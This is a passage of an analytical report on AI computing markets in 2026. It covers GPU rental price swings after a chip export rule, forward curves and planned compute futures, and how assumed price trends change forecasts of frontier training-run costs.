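- Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

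When a Chinese company loses access to GPUs, others can rent them, and new chips meant for data centres in Southeast Asia can go elsewhere.

In the week after the rule took effect, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. SpaceX owns xAI and rents out much of its computing. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a report by the Chinese news service 财联社 reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026), gives the fullest account of the note. The new price was about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid, so small customers no longer paid extra for scarce chips. Rents had still been rising a few weeks earlier, when SemiAnalysis last updated its model.

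The note also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% less than the $6.53 on Ornn's index of completed trades.

At the end of the month, The Information described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), The Information found that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30–40% within a few weeks. It attributed the drop to the new rule, as well as to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres, which had reduced AI companies' demand for chips. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of the AI company Featherless AI, said its latest three- to five-year contracts for B200 and B300 chips cost 20% less than the average in October.

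### How much of the fall did the rule cause?

The rule can't have started the fall, because some rents peaked before the government filed it.

| Chip | Peak on Ornn's index | Rent in late November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October, about $14.30 | $10.87 | −24% |
| B200 | 8 November, about $9.95 | $9.07 | −8.8% |
| H200 | 11 November, about $7.77 | $6.53 | −16% |

The peak rents are calculated from the late-November rents and the reported percentage falls. B300 rents had been dropping for about a month when the rule appeared. Some providers may have acted before then, because Nvidia had already told partners abroad to keep at least 51% of their use for non-Chinese customers, Downing (2026) reported on 9 November in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. That could help explain the falls in B200 and H200 rents, but not the fall in B300 rents.

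SpaceX's cut looks less dramatic beside these figures. Its old price was slightly above the B300's October peak, and the middle of its new price range is close to the B300's late-November rent. SpaceX probably followed the market down instead of leading it. According to SemiAnalysis, it also had its own reasons to cut, since most of its contracts are short and it expects a large number of newer chips in 2027.

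The H200 offer is ambiguous too. At $5 an hour, an H200 costs $5.05 per petaFLOP/s-hour, while a B200 at $11, the middle of SpaceX's new range, costs $4.89. SpaceX may have priced the older chip so that computing costs about the same on both. A customer who rents thousands of GPUs also usually gets a discount from the market rent. And $5 is still about twice what an H200 should cost to supply, if its costs are similar to an H100's.

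Charlie Scheiner, head of markets at the price index provider Ornn, told TechCrunch that on-demand rents had dipped slightly when the rule came in, but called this a one-time decrease. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, which also provides price indexes, had seen no evidence of an effect on demand in the company's prices or in conversations with others in the industry. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, estimated that perhaps 1 GW of computing might return to the market, which was a lot but not enough to cause an extreme glut. InternetUA relayed their comments in early December.

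Ornn's B200 price supports Scheiner so far. It slipped only from $9.07 in late November to $8.92 in early December.

Puklowski's estimate is harder to interpret. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centres at the end of 2025, and if the rest of the world got as much computing from each gigawatt as OpenAI did, the world had about 13–18 GW in total. Adding the roughly 22 GW of new data centres estimated earlier for 2026 gives 35–40 GW. With an elasticity of 0.5, 1 GW returning to the market would reduce rents by 5–6%, slightly less than the fall in Ornn's B200 price. But if customers hold 90% of the capacity under contract, the returning gigawatt would increase the capacity available to rent by a quarter or more, and rents for that capacity could fall by 36–40%.

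More capacity may also become available because data centres have until February to get licences or stop serving their Chinese customers, though Puklowski said that companies that run AI models for others had already cut ties. New chips could add more to supply than old ones. Bank researchers cited by InternetUA expect the rules to reduce Nvidia's sales by up to $66 billion in 2027. At about $37,000 each, that is up to 1.8 million GPUs, which would need around 3.5 GW. If Nvidia still makes them, it will have to find other buyers.

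### Why contract rents can fall while spot rents hold

Ornn's and Silicon Data's indexes track what a GPU costs to rent now. A three-year contract also covers 2028 and 2029, so its price depends on what both sides expect to happen by then. Ornn and Silicon Data therefore mostly didn't answer the question The Information raised.

If we ignore interest and any discount for commitment, a fair contract rent is the average of the short-term rents the customer would otherwise pay. Suppose a B200 rents for $9 an hour now, and everybody expects the rent to average $9 in the first year, $8 in the second and $7 in the third. A three-year contract should then cost $8 an hour. If news of a large supply of chips in 2028 changes those expectations to $9, $4.50 and $3, the fair contract rent falls 31% to $5.50, even though the current short-term rent is still $9.

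Short-term rents can also jump while rents on three-year contracts barely change. This happens if a power failure shuts several large sites for a month, because one month is a small part of a three-year term.

The November figures suggest that sellers had become less confident about rents in 2028 than about rents the following month. On-demand B200 rents fell 9%, while Cheah's contracts of three to five years cost 20% less and some multi-year contracts cost 30–40% less. The B300 is an exception, because its price on Ornn's index fell 24%.

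This pattern could have other causes. A neocloud that needs a signed contract to get a bank loan may accept a low rent for several years, even if it expects rents to stay high. The 30–40% figure also applies only to some contracts, and it comes from people who buy, sell and broker them rather than from a published index. A few deals by sellers in a hurry could account for it.

Price trends may also depend on cluster size. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Musk confirmed groups of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, but said large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Training a large model requires thousands of GPUs that exchange data constantly, so a developer can't replace one big cluster with fifty small ones in different places. If Musk is right, there was a surplus of small clusters and a shortage of large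 ones. However, SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk had a reason to play down a price cut.

### The case for a lasting glut

Some AI startups are trying to sublet servers they no longer need, according to brokers interviewed for The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Faisal (2026) explains in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* that the startups have to keep paying for GPUs that sit idle between training runs. One of the startups earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so lack of cash is not its reason for subletting.

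Subletting can happen in a shortage as well as a glut. SemiAnalysis also reported it in spring, and compared it to people profiting from a shortage by renting out their flats during the Monaco Grand Prix. By December, however, startups were trying to sublet while rents on multi-year contracts were falling, as one would expect if customers had hoarded GPUs and were starting to give them up.

Demand may also be growing more slowly. InternetUA reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, and Ramp, which tracks companies' spending, both see slower growth in AI use, with some customers freezing their budgets. Each company sees only a small part of the market, but according to the table above, such a slowdown would push rents down.

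Supply will keep growing. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. The new chips are also faster than their predecessors, but they will lower rental prices only if their owners have the power to run them, which is uncertain.

Nvidia's support for its customers could prolong a surplus. Parekh reports that by July 2026 Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments for new data centres. These include promises to pay landlords if a neocloud defaults and to buy computing that neoclouds can't sell. A provider with such a guarantee can build even when it isn't sure of finding customers, because Nvidia would bear part of any loss.

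But Nvidia's promises to buy computing from some neoclouds make a sudden fall in rents less likely. InternetUA puts these promises at up to $32 billion. At $5 per GPU-hour, $32 billion would rent about 730,000 GPUs for a year, more than could run on the gigawatt that Puklowski thinks Chinese customers might leave behind. Nvidia's researchers were short of GPUs in April and could use some of them. The rest would reach the market only if Nvidia rented them out again.

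Tighter credit pushes GPU rents down at first and up later. Yields on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15% in October, and the shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15–20% in a week. A provider that urgently needs cash can't leave GPUs idle waiting for a better offer, so it cuts its prices. But it also orders fewer chips, which reduces supply a year or so later. Falling rents also discourage orders by making new hardware less profitable. Unless Nvidia's guarantees interfere, a glut caused by expensive credit should therefore correct itself.

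### The case for renewed scarcity

In early December, B200 rents were well above those of three months earlier on both Ornn's and SemiAnalysis' indexes, despite the dip in November. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), said that companies that wanted 1,024 or more connected GPUs couldn't find them even if they offered more than November's prices. Baker also expects AI developers to run more experiments as AI takes over more of the research, so spending on training could grow even if the final training run became cheap.

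Anthropic's decision on the H200s doesn't show that it needs less computing. The cluster, at about 70 MW, is small compared with what Anthropic rents, and would cost about $180 million a month at $5 per GPU-hour. From December, Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Epoch AI put the original deal in May at up to $15 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a month. Google pays SpaceX another $920 million a month under an agreement that runs until June 2029, and Musk says Google has asked for more.

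Longer-term predictions of scarcity are bolder. According to Tunguz, Bank of America projected in spring that demand would exceed supply through 2029. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund, told its investors that the market was wrong to treat high rents as an ordinary commodity cycle. He expects AI systems to speed up AI research so much that rents reach hundreds of dollars an hour. For a B200's rent to rise from $9 to $200 an hour with an elasticity of 0.5, demand would have to outgrow supply by a factor of 4.7. By the same calculation, demand outgrew supply by a factor of only about 1.25 in the year to November 2026, when agents spread and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly.

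Almost everyone who predicts scarcity gains from it. Musk rents out GPUs, Baker was an early investor in Nvidia, and Aschenbrenner's fund has a large stake in Anthropic. Michael Burry, by contrast, wrote that the fall was only beginning if the reports were true, but he has been criticising AI companies' accounts for more than a year. The rents people paid are better evidence than these opinions. They show that the shortage eased in November but was far from over. A provider renting out a B200 at almost $9 still earned much more than it cost to supply. The fall in multi-year rents is the best reason to doubt that the shortage will last through 2028.

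Anthropic's plans could matter as much as the new export rule. Its executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk says Anthropic told him it would very probably stay and wanted much more. After early 2027, the agreement can end with 90 days' notice. At $11 per GPU-hour, $3.1 billion a month pays for about 390,000 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly three quarters of a gigawatt. If Anthropic moves its work to new capacity at Google or Amazon, SpaceX will have to find other customers for all those GPUs just as Nvidia's next generation of chips arrives.

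## How well have forecasts of computing prices done?

The checkable forecasts of 2026 GPU rents were far too low. In November 2025, Silicon Data's prices for future rentals implied that a B200 would cost $3.91 an hour a year later, but it cost $7.21. Well-known AI forecasts mostly assume a long, steady fall in the cost of computation, an assumption that has been much more accurate over five or six years than it was in 2026.

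### How today's contracts imply a future rent

If a contract's rent is roughly the average of the short-term rents expected over its term, then contracts of different lengths together imply a price for each later period. Salas, in *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*, distinguishes three prices:

- the spot rate, which a renter pays now
- the term rate, which a renter agrees today for a fixed period
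- the forward rate, which is the later rent implied by the term rates

(In this usage "spot" just means current. It doesn't mean capacity that the provider can take back.)

Suppose a B200 costs $8 an hour on a one-year contract and $7 on a two-year contract. Over two years, the longer contract costs as much as paying $7 in each year, or $14 for one hour in each. The one-year contract accounts for $8 of that, which leaves $6 for the second year:

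second-year forward rate = 2 × two-year rate − one-year rate = $14 − $8 = $6

With interest at 10% a year, the answer is $5.90, because money paid in the second year is worth less today. Repeating the calculation for longer contracts gives a series of future rents, called a forward curve.

Traders can keep these prices consistent. If somebody offered $6.50 for the second year alone, a trader could sign the two-year contract at $7, sublet the first year at $8 and the second at $6.50, and make $0.50. This works only if the contract allows subletting and the trader can find a tenant.

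A GPU-hour can't be stored, so the price agreed now for renting a GPU next year can be far above or below today's rent. In the oil market, a trader who thinks next year's price is too high can buy oil now, store it and sell it for later delivery, which keeps the two prices close together.

The contracts have to be comparable. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compiles the annual revenue per megawatt of AI computing under contracts of different lengths. The last column assumes that each megawatt powers 500 Blackwell GPUs around the clock.

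| Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | About $40 million | 9.13 |
| IREN, three years | Over $20 million | 4.57 |
| Nscale, average, five years | $13.45 million | 3.07 |
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | 2.21 |

Applying the formula to the two IREN contracts gives a rent of about −$1.33 an hour for the fourth and fifth years, which would mean IREN paying Microsoft to use its chips. The contracts have different dates and customers, so they don't form a curve. A curve requires prices for the same chip, on similar terms, at the same time, and few companies disclose those.

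### Why a forward rate is not a pure forecast

A forward rate also includes what each side pays for certainty. Suppose a B200 rents for $7 now and both sides expect the same price next year. A neocloud that needs a signed contract to get a loan may accept $6.30, which would look like a forecast of a 10% fall. A developer that would lose customers if it ran out of computing may pay $7.70, which would look like a forecast of a rise.

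Providers and customers in this market both have reasons to commit in advance. An earlier SemiAnalysis article advised providers to sign long contracts where possible, to protect themselves from falling prices. By April 2026, some customers were paying more than the on-demand rent to lock in GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026). An outsider who sees only the forward rate can't tell how much of it is this premium and how much is the expected rent.

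### The curve's first test

Silicon Data compared its November 2025 curve with actual rents and published the result on 1 December 2026. The curve had implied a 15% fall in the B200's rent, but B200 and H100 rents both rose 57%. Rents were above the curve in all 12 months.

Simpler forecasts from the same starting point provide a comparison.

| Forecast made in November 2025 | B200 rent for November 2026 | Error |
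|---|---|---|
| No change | $4.59 | 36% too low |
| Forward curve | $3.91 | 46% too low |
| Rent halves every 2.5 years | $3.48 | 52% too low |
| Rent halves every 1.7 years | $3.05 | 58% too low |

The curve did worse than assuming no change in rents, but better than assuming that rents follow price-performance. Risk explains little of the curve's error, because even if providers had accepted 20% less than the rent they expected in return for certainty, they would have expected only $4.89.

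More likely, hardly anyone foresaw how quickly demand would grow. SemiAnalysis reported that Jensen Huang had said "you couldn't even give Hoppers away" once Blackwell chips shipped in volume. Traders on Kalshi also doubted that Ornn's B200 price would pass its May peak. The price had passed that peak by November, though the traders' bets may have covered a shorter period.

Twelve misses in a row are weaker evidence of bias than 12 independent misses would be, because rents carry over from month to month. If rents jump early in the year and stay high, the forecast will be too low in every later month, so the 12 misses may mostly reflect a single large error. If each month were a separate coin toss, the chance of 12 misses on the low side would be 1 in 4,096.

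Silicon Data didn't launch the curve as a product until April 2026, so outsiders couldn't check the November version or trade on it when it would have been useful. The curve has also been tested on only one year, which isn't enough to show whether such curves are usually too low.

### What the current curve implies

On 1 December 2026, Silicon Data's curve for the B200 showed a 12-month rate of $6.72 and a 24-month rate of $5.99, compared with a current rent of $7.21. If these are the prices of one- and two-year contracts, the formula gives $5.26 for the second year, 27% below the current rent. If they are instead the implied rents 12 and 24 months later, rents would be 7% and 17% below the current level at those dates.

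Either way, the curve slopes down, which traders call backwardation. Salas reads backwardation as a sign that the market expects more supply, weaker demand or both, and an upward slope, called contango, as a sign of lasting scarcity. That reading fits the cuts in multi-year rents in November. But the curve also sloped down in November 2025, just before rents rose 57%.

The curve doesn't imply a collapse, since even $5.26 is slightly more than the $4.97 that a B200-hour costs to supply in the earlier model. The curve gives no range around its prices, and an error as large as last year's could turn $6.72 into anything from $3.64 to $12.39. A company can use the curve to judge whether a contract offer is expensive today, but as a forecast of rents in late 2027, it is little better than a guess that they will be somewhat lower.

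### Would a futures market forecast better?

Silicon Data's curve comes from a model fitted to rental data. Argus Media's *Commodity Forward Curves Primer* defines a forward curve more strictly, as a series of prices at which people trade, or could trade, today for later delivery. The futures that CME Group planned for its NYMEX exchange would produce such prices. Anyone who thought a price was too low could buy the contract and profit if they were right. CME argues that the contracts would give the market a public reference price and a view of future AI spending.

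The contracts would also let companies hedge. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 B200s next June and buys 1,000 of the 730-hour contracts at $7 an hour. If the index averages $9 that month, the developer receives $2 × 730 × 1,000 = $1.46 million, which covers the extra rent. If it averages $5, the developer pays $1.46 million but rents its GPUs for less. A neocloud that fears falling rents would sell the contracts.

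Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that the hedge works only if the index moves with the rent the developer pays. CME's contracts settle against Silicon Data's indexes of on-demand rents, but most of the money is in longer contracts. An index and contract rents can diverge badly. In SemiAnalysis's H100 figures last winter, the one-year contract rent jumped while the composite index fell slightly. A developer who had hedged a one-year renewal with futures on that composite would have lost money on the hedge and also paid the higher rent.

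The CFTC's doubts are mostly about the underlying computing market. Its request for comment, published on 21 August 2026, proposes no new rules. According to *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie, the CFTC observes that computing markets are fragmented and that buyers and sellers mostly set prices in private deals. Another law firm, Sidley (2026), lists market concentration and uncertainty over what exactly the underlying commodity is among the other problems.

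Private deals matter because American exchanges are allowed to list only futures that are hard to manipulate. A trader holding 10,000 contracts gains $730,000 for every ten cents the index rises. If a handful of visible rentals could move the index that far, the trader might deliberately overpay for them. Manipulating an index becomes more expensive as it draws on more prices.

*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, asked why its contract needed such a long review when Kalshi already offered something similar. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) quotes the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, who is enthusiastic about a market that he thinks "will power the intelligence economy". It also quotes Don Wilson, who expects such contracts to make it cheaper to raise capital. Wilson founded DRW, an investor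 in Silicon Data. After CME's planned launch date had passed without approval, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October.

Futures prices would also include risk premiums, and traders in November 2025 would probably have shared the general belief that GPU rental prices were about to fall. But a futures market would have shown sooner that traders had changed their minds.

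### What AI forecasts assume about prices

Forecasts of AI progress depend on an assumption about how much computing developers will be able to use. This assumption takes different forms, and only some of them can be compared directly with GPU rental prices.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) uses the human brain and evolution as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. It then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Cotra assumed that the cost of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, based on the price-performance of hardware, and eventually level off. She separately assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this amount would double every two years after that.

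Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models computing prices as a result of hardware research, instead of assuming a fixed halving time. In the model, research increases the computation that a dollar buys, with diminishing returns, and speeds up once AI systems can do some of it. More demand for AI therefore makes computing cheaper in the long run, because it funds more research. In 2026, more demand made computing more expensive. Both effects can occur because a shortage raises rents within weeks while research takes years to reach the market, but the model describes only the effect of research.

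Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) is mainly about quantity. It projects that the world's AI computing power will grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with 1.65 times as many chips each year and chips that are 1.35 times as good. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, which is faster than Dean's average rate. Demand grew even faster than supply, so rents didn't fall as sharply as the growth in supply alone might have suggested.

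| Forecast | What follows a trend | Assumed rate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Cost of computation, based on purchase prices | Halves every 2.5 years | Halved every 1.7 years for chip buyers from 2023; rose 57% for renters in the latest year |
| Davidson, 2023 | Computation per dollar of hardware | Depends on research | Up 49% a year for chip buyers from 2023 |
| Dean, 2025 | Quantity of computing | 2.25-fold a year | About 3-fold in 2025 |
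| Rule of thumb described by Patel | H100 rent | $2 in 2024, $1 in 2026 | $2.40 on one-year contracts in April 2026 |

The forecasts based on purchase prices were, if anything, too cautious about progress in chips. Only the rule of thumb predicts rental prices directly, and it was off by more than half. A forecaster who uses a purchase-price trend to estimate the costs of a developer that rents its GPUs makes the same error, but it is harder to notice.

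### What can one bad year say about a ten-year trend?

Rental price records go back far enough for a rough test of Cotra's rate. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in late 2020, or about $13.20 per petaFLOP/s-hour. The table compares that price, halved every 2.5 years, with B200 rents in Silicon Data's index.

| Dollars per petaFLOP/s-hour | November 2020 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
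| Halving every 2.5 years | 13.20 | 3.30 | 2.50 |
| Market rent | 13.20 | 2.04 | 3.20 |

Cotra's rate looked too pessimistic in November 2025, when computation cost 38% less than the rate implied, but a year later computation cost 28% more than implied. A single year's rents lengthened the measured halving time from 1.9 years to 2.9 years.

The starting price is uncertain because Amazon is an expensive provider. If a typical A100 rented for a third less in 2020, the halving times would be 2.4 and 4.1 years. But consumer prices rose by about a quarter or more over the six years, so the fall in constant dollars was larger than the table shows. Even so, an assumption that rents would fall substantially between 2020 and 2026 was correct, and the 2026 rise reversed only part of that fall.

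The same price surprise can imply very different future prices. Suppose a fixed amount of computation costs $1 today, and a forecaster expects its price to halve every 2.5 years for ten years. Instead, the price rises 57% in the first year.

| What happens after the first year | Price after two years | Price after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The price drops back to the old trend within a year | $0.57 | $0.06 |
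| It falls at the old rate from its new level | $1.19 | $0.13 |
| It stays at its new level | $1.57 | $1.57 |

All three paths are identical at the end of the first year, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from that year's rents. In the first, the surprise doesn't change the ten-year forecast. In the second, prices reach the old trend's levels 2.6 years late. The trend itself is wrong only in the third, where the price by the second year is almost three times the price on the first path.

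A year of data is enough to reject a narrow forecast of rents one year ahead. A company that budgeted $3.91 an hour for B200s in November 2026 could afford just over half the GPU-hours it had planned, whatever happens to rents by 2035.

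## How much do price assumptions change the forecast cost of training?

Over four years, the assumed price trend changes the forecast cost of a given training run about tenfold. It has much less effect on when the largest run will cost $10 billion, because developers have been making their runs about five times as large each year, which outweighs any of the price trends below.

### The cost of one large run

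The cost of a training run is the hourly rent per GPU times the number of GPU-hours. The number of GPU-hours depends on the chip's peak speed and on utilisation. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of the largest known run (xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI), would need about 700 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. It would cost $1.4 billion at $2 per GPU-hour and $2.1 billion at $3. With 200,000 H100s, it would take almost five months.

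An error in utilisation affects the forecast cost as much as an error in rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same formula but assume 15–35% utilisation for most training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links. They assume at most 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. At 20% utilisation and $3 an hour, the 10^27 FLOP run would cost $4.2 billion.

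### The same run four years later

The table starts from $2.1 billion at the end of 2026 and applies four price trends. The first two are the fast and slow estimates of price-performance growth from earlier sections, assuming renters get the full benefit.

| Price trend | Cost after four years, compared with today | Cost of the 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar grows 49% a year | 20% | $0.4 billion |
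| Computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | 33% | $0.7 billion |
| Flat | 100% | $2.1 billion |
| Cost rises 20% a year | 207% | $4.4 billion |

The highest cost is ten times the lowest because the gap compounds. The cost of the run falls by a factor of 1.49 a year on the first trend and rises by a factor of 1.2 a year on the last, so the ratio between the two costs grows by a factor of 1.79 a year, or about 10 over four years.

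The last two trends would be hard to sustain for four years. If the world's AI computing power tripled again in 2026, the equivalent of roughly 40 million H100s is now running. At the late-November rent of $3.08 an hour, renting them all for a year would cost about $1.1 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grew at that rate for four years, a year's rent would be $42 trillion at flat prices, more than a third of today's world economic output, or $87 trillion if prices rose 20% a year. Customers couldn't pay that unless AI had already transformed the economy, so either the price would fall or supply would have to grow much more slowly.

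Flat prices would also make renting out new chips extremely profitable. A B200-hour costs about $4.97 to supply in the earlier model and rents for $7.21. If the cost of supplying the same computation halved every 2.5 years, it would fall to $1.64 after four years, less than a quarter of the flat rent. Providers would order every chip they could get. Nvidia and its suppliers could take the profit by raising their own prices, which would stop price-performance from improving but give customers a strong reason to switch to rival chips. A shortage can hold prices up for a year or two, as in 2026. For it to last four years, chip factories or power supplies would have to keep falling behind demand despite those profits.

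### When does a run cost $10 billion?

In *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The next table starts again from a 10^27 FLOP run that costs $2.1 billion at the end of 2026. It shows when the largest run passes each threshold if runs grow fivefold a year, and if they grow only 2.5-fold, in line with chip sales.

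| Price trend | $10 billion, fivefold growth | $100 billion, fivefold growth | $10 billion, 2.5-fold growth | $100 billion, 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% more per dollar each year | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 | End of 2029 | Mid-2034 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | Early 2028 | Late 2029 | Mid-2029 | Start of 2033 |
| Flat | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2031 |
| Cost rises 20% a year | Late 2027 | Early 2029 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

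If training runs grow fivefold a year, the choice of price trend shifts the date when a run costs $10 billion by about five months, and the date when one costs $100 billion by about a year. At that rate, runs become ten times as large in 17 months, so even a tenfold error in price shifts either date by less than a year and a half. If runs grow only 2.5-fold a year, the choice of price trend shifts the $100 billion date by four years.

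Price and growth aren't independent, though. When chips are scarce, computing stays expensive and developers can't easily increase the size of their training runs fivefold a year. The flat price trend therefore fits better with 2.5-fold growth, and the 49% trend with fivefold growth. Forecast training costs under those two combinations reach $10 billion within about six months of each other, in 2028.

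The size of today's largest training run, where the forecast starts, is also uncertain. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it would now be close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP and cost about $10 billion at $3 per GPU-hour. No known run is that large. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause: companies ran out of GPUs while they waited for data centres, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Developers also disclose less than they used to, so some larger runs may be secret.

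Part of the past growth came from lengthening training runs, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Beyond about nine months, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs should reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

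### Who doesn't pay the market rent?

In late 2026, one developer could pay more than twice as much as another for the same training run. The table gives the cost of 10^27 FLOP at several prices from earlier sections.

| How the developer gets its computing | Dollars per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rents at the late November 2026 index price | 3.08 | $2.2 billion |
| Signed a one-year contract in April 2026 | 2.40 | $1.7 billion |
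| Owns H100s and uses them every hour | 1.91 | $1.3 billion |
| Signed a one-year contract in October 2025 | 1.70 | $1.2 billion |
| Owns custom chips | 1.27 | $0.9 billion |

The last row is a rough estimate for a company like Google. It applies the TPU v6e's 5.9-fold advantage in performance per dollar to the chip alone, which accounts for about $0.77 of the $1.91. If servers, networks, space and electricity cost as much per operation as they do for an H100, the total falls by only a third.

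A developer that owns its GPUs spends less on training, but it may give up rent by using them. SpaceX could train a model on its own H100s for $1.91 an hour or rent them out for $3.08. If it has a tenant waiting, the opportunity cost of training is $3.08 an hour. The $1.91 figure is right for forecasting how much cash a developer needs, and the $3.08 figure is right for judging whether a run is worth doing.

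OpenAI and Anthropic mostly don't face this choice, because their cloud partners own virtually all of the computing they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The dates of their contracts matter more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share-sale filing as showing about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing. If a developer's contracts last three years and a third come up for renewal each year, a 57% jump in rents raises its average price by only about 19% after the first year's renewals. A fall in rents would lower its average price just as gradually.

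Renters in a hurry can also pay more than the index. Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year, covered a data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s and part of a second site. That works out to at most $5.71 per H100-hour, or less if the second site is counted. Epoch AI thought the price might include a large premium.

### What published estimates count

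Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, set out the standard method for estimating what a run costs a developer that owns its chips. Their method charges the run for the value the hardware loses while the run is using it:

1. Multiply the price of the chip by about 1.64 for the rest of the server, then by 1.23 for the network.
2. Reduce the result by 28% for each year since the chip came out, because newer chips offer more for the same money.
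3. Charge the run for its share of the next year's loss, using the formula below.
4. Add electricity.

loss of value ≈ value of a chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million and its training run cost $40 million. The run cost much less because it includes only the value the hardware lost during training, plus running costs such as electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. If the A100 had been available for two years by then, the hardware's value would have fallen to about $420 million before training began. It would have lost another 8%, or about $35 million, over 95 days of training. Electricity explains much of the remaining $5 million.

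This method assumes a version of Moore's law. The 28% comes from an estimate that price-performance grows about 38% a year. If it grew 49% a year, a new chip would lose value faster, and the estimated hardware cost of today's run would rise by almost a quarter. If the price of computation stayed flat, a chip wouldn't lose value until it wore out, and the formula would count only electricity. Cottier and colleagues found that the growth in training costs hardly changed when they varied depreciation within reasonable limits, but the cost of an individual run in a year like 2026 is much less certain.

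Multiplying chip-hours by cloud rental prices gives training costs about twice as high, on average, as estimates based on owned hardware. The paper attributes the difference to developers owning their chips or negotiating private deals. Estimated costs have grown at a similar rate under both methods since 2016, by 2.4-fold a year for owned hardware and 2.5-fold for rented.

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4 and that the run cost $490 million by either method, with rents of $1.90–2.20 an hour. H100 rents had by then fallen close to the cost of supply. At $3.08 an hour, the same run would cost $760 million. The 246 million hours imply a very high utilisation of about 57%. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run, or one of the estimates may be wrong, since both rely on vague public statements.

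Uncertainty about GPU-hours can be larger than uncertainty about price. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000–100,000 H100s running for 90–165 days at $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. The price varies by a factor of two, but the GPU-hours vary by more than a factor of four, from 86 million to 396 million. The low values together give a cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion.

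For small models, the GPU-hours are often known exactly, so the estimated cost depends on the assumed hourly price. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports training a two-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming cards for $6,900. The training used 22,514 GPU-hours, which implies a price of about $0.31 an hour. At the median on-demand rent of $0.72 an hour that Sarı reported in November, it would have cost about $16,200.

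Known training costs have grown more slowly than forecasters expected. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026 had cost around $400 million in 2023 dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

### Experiments and staff

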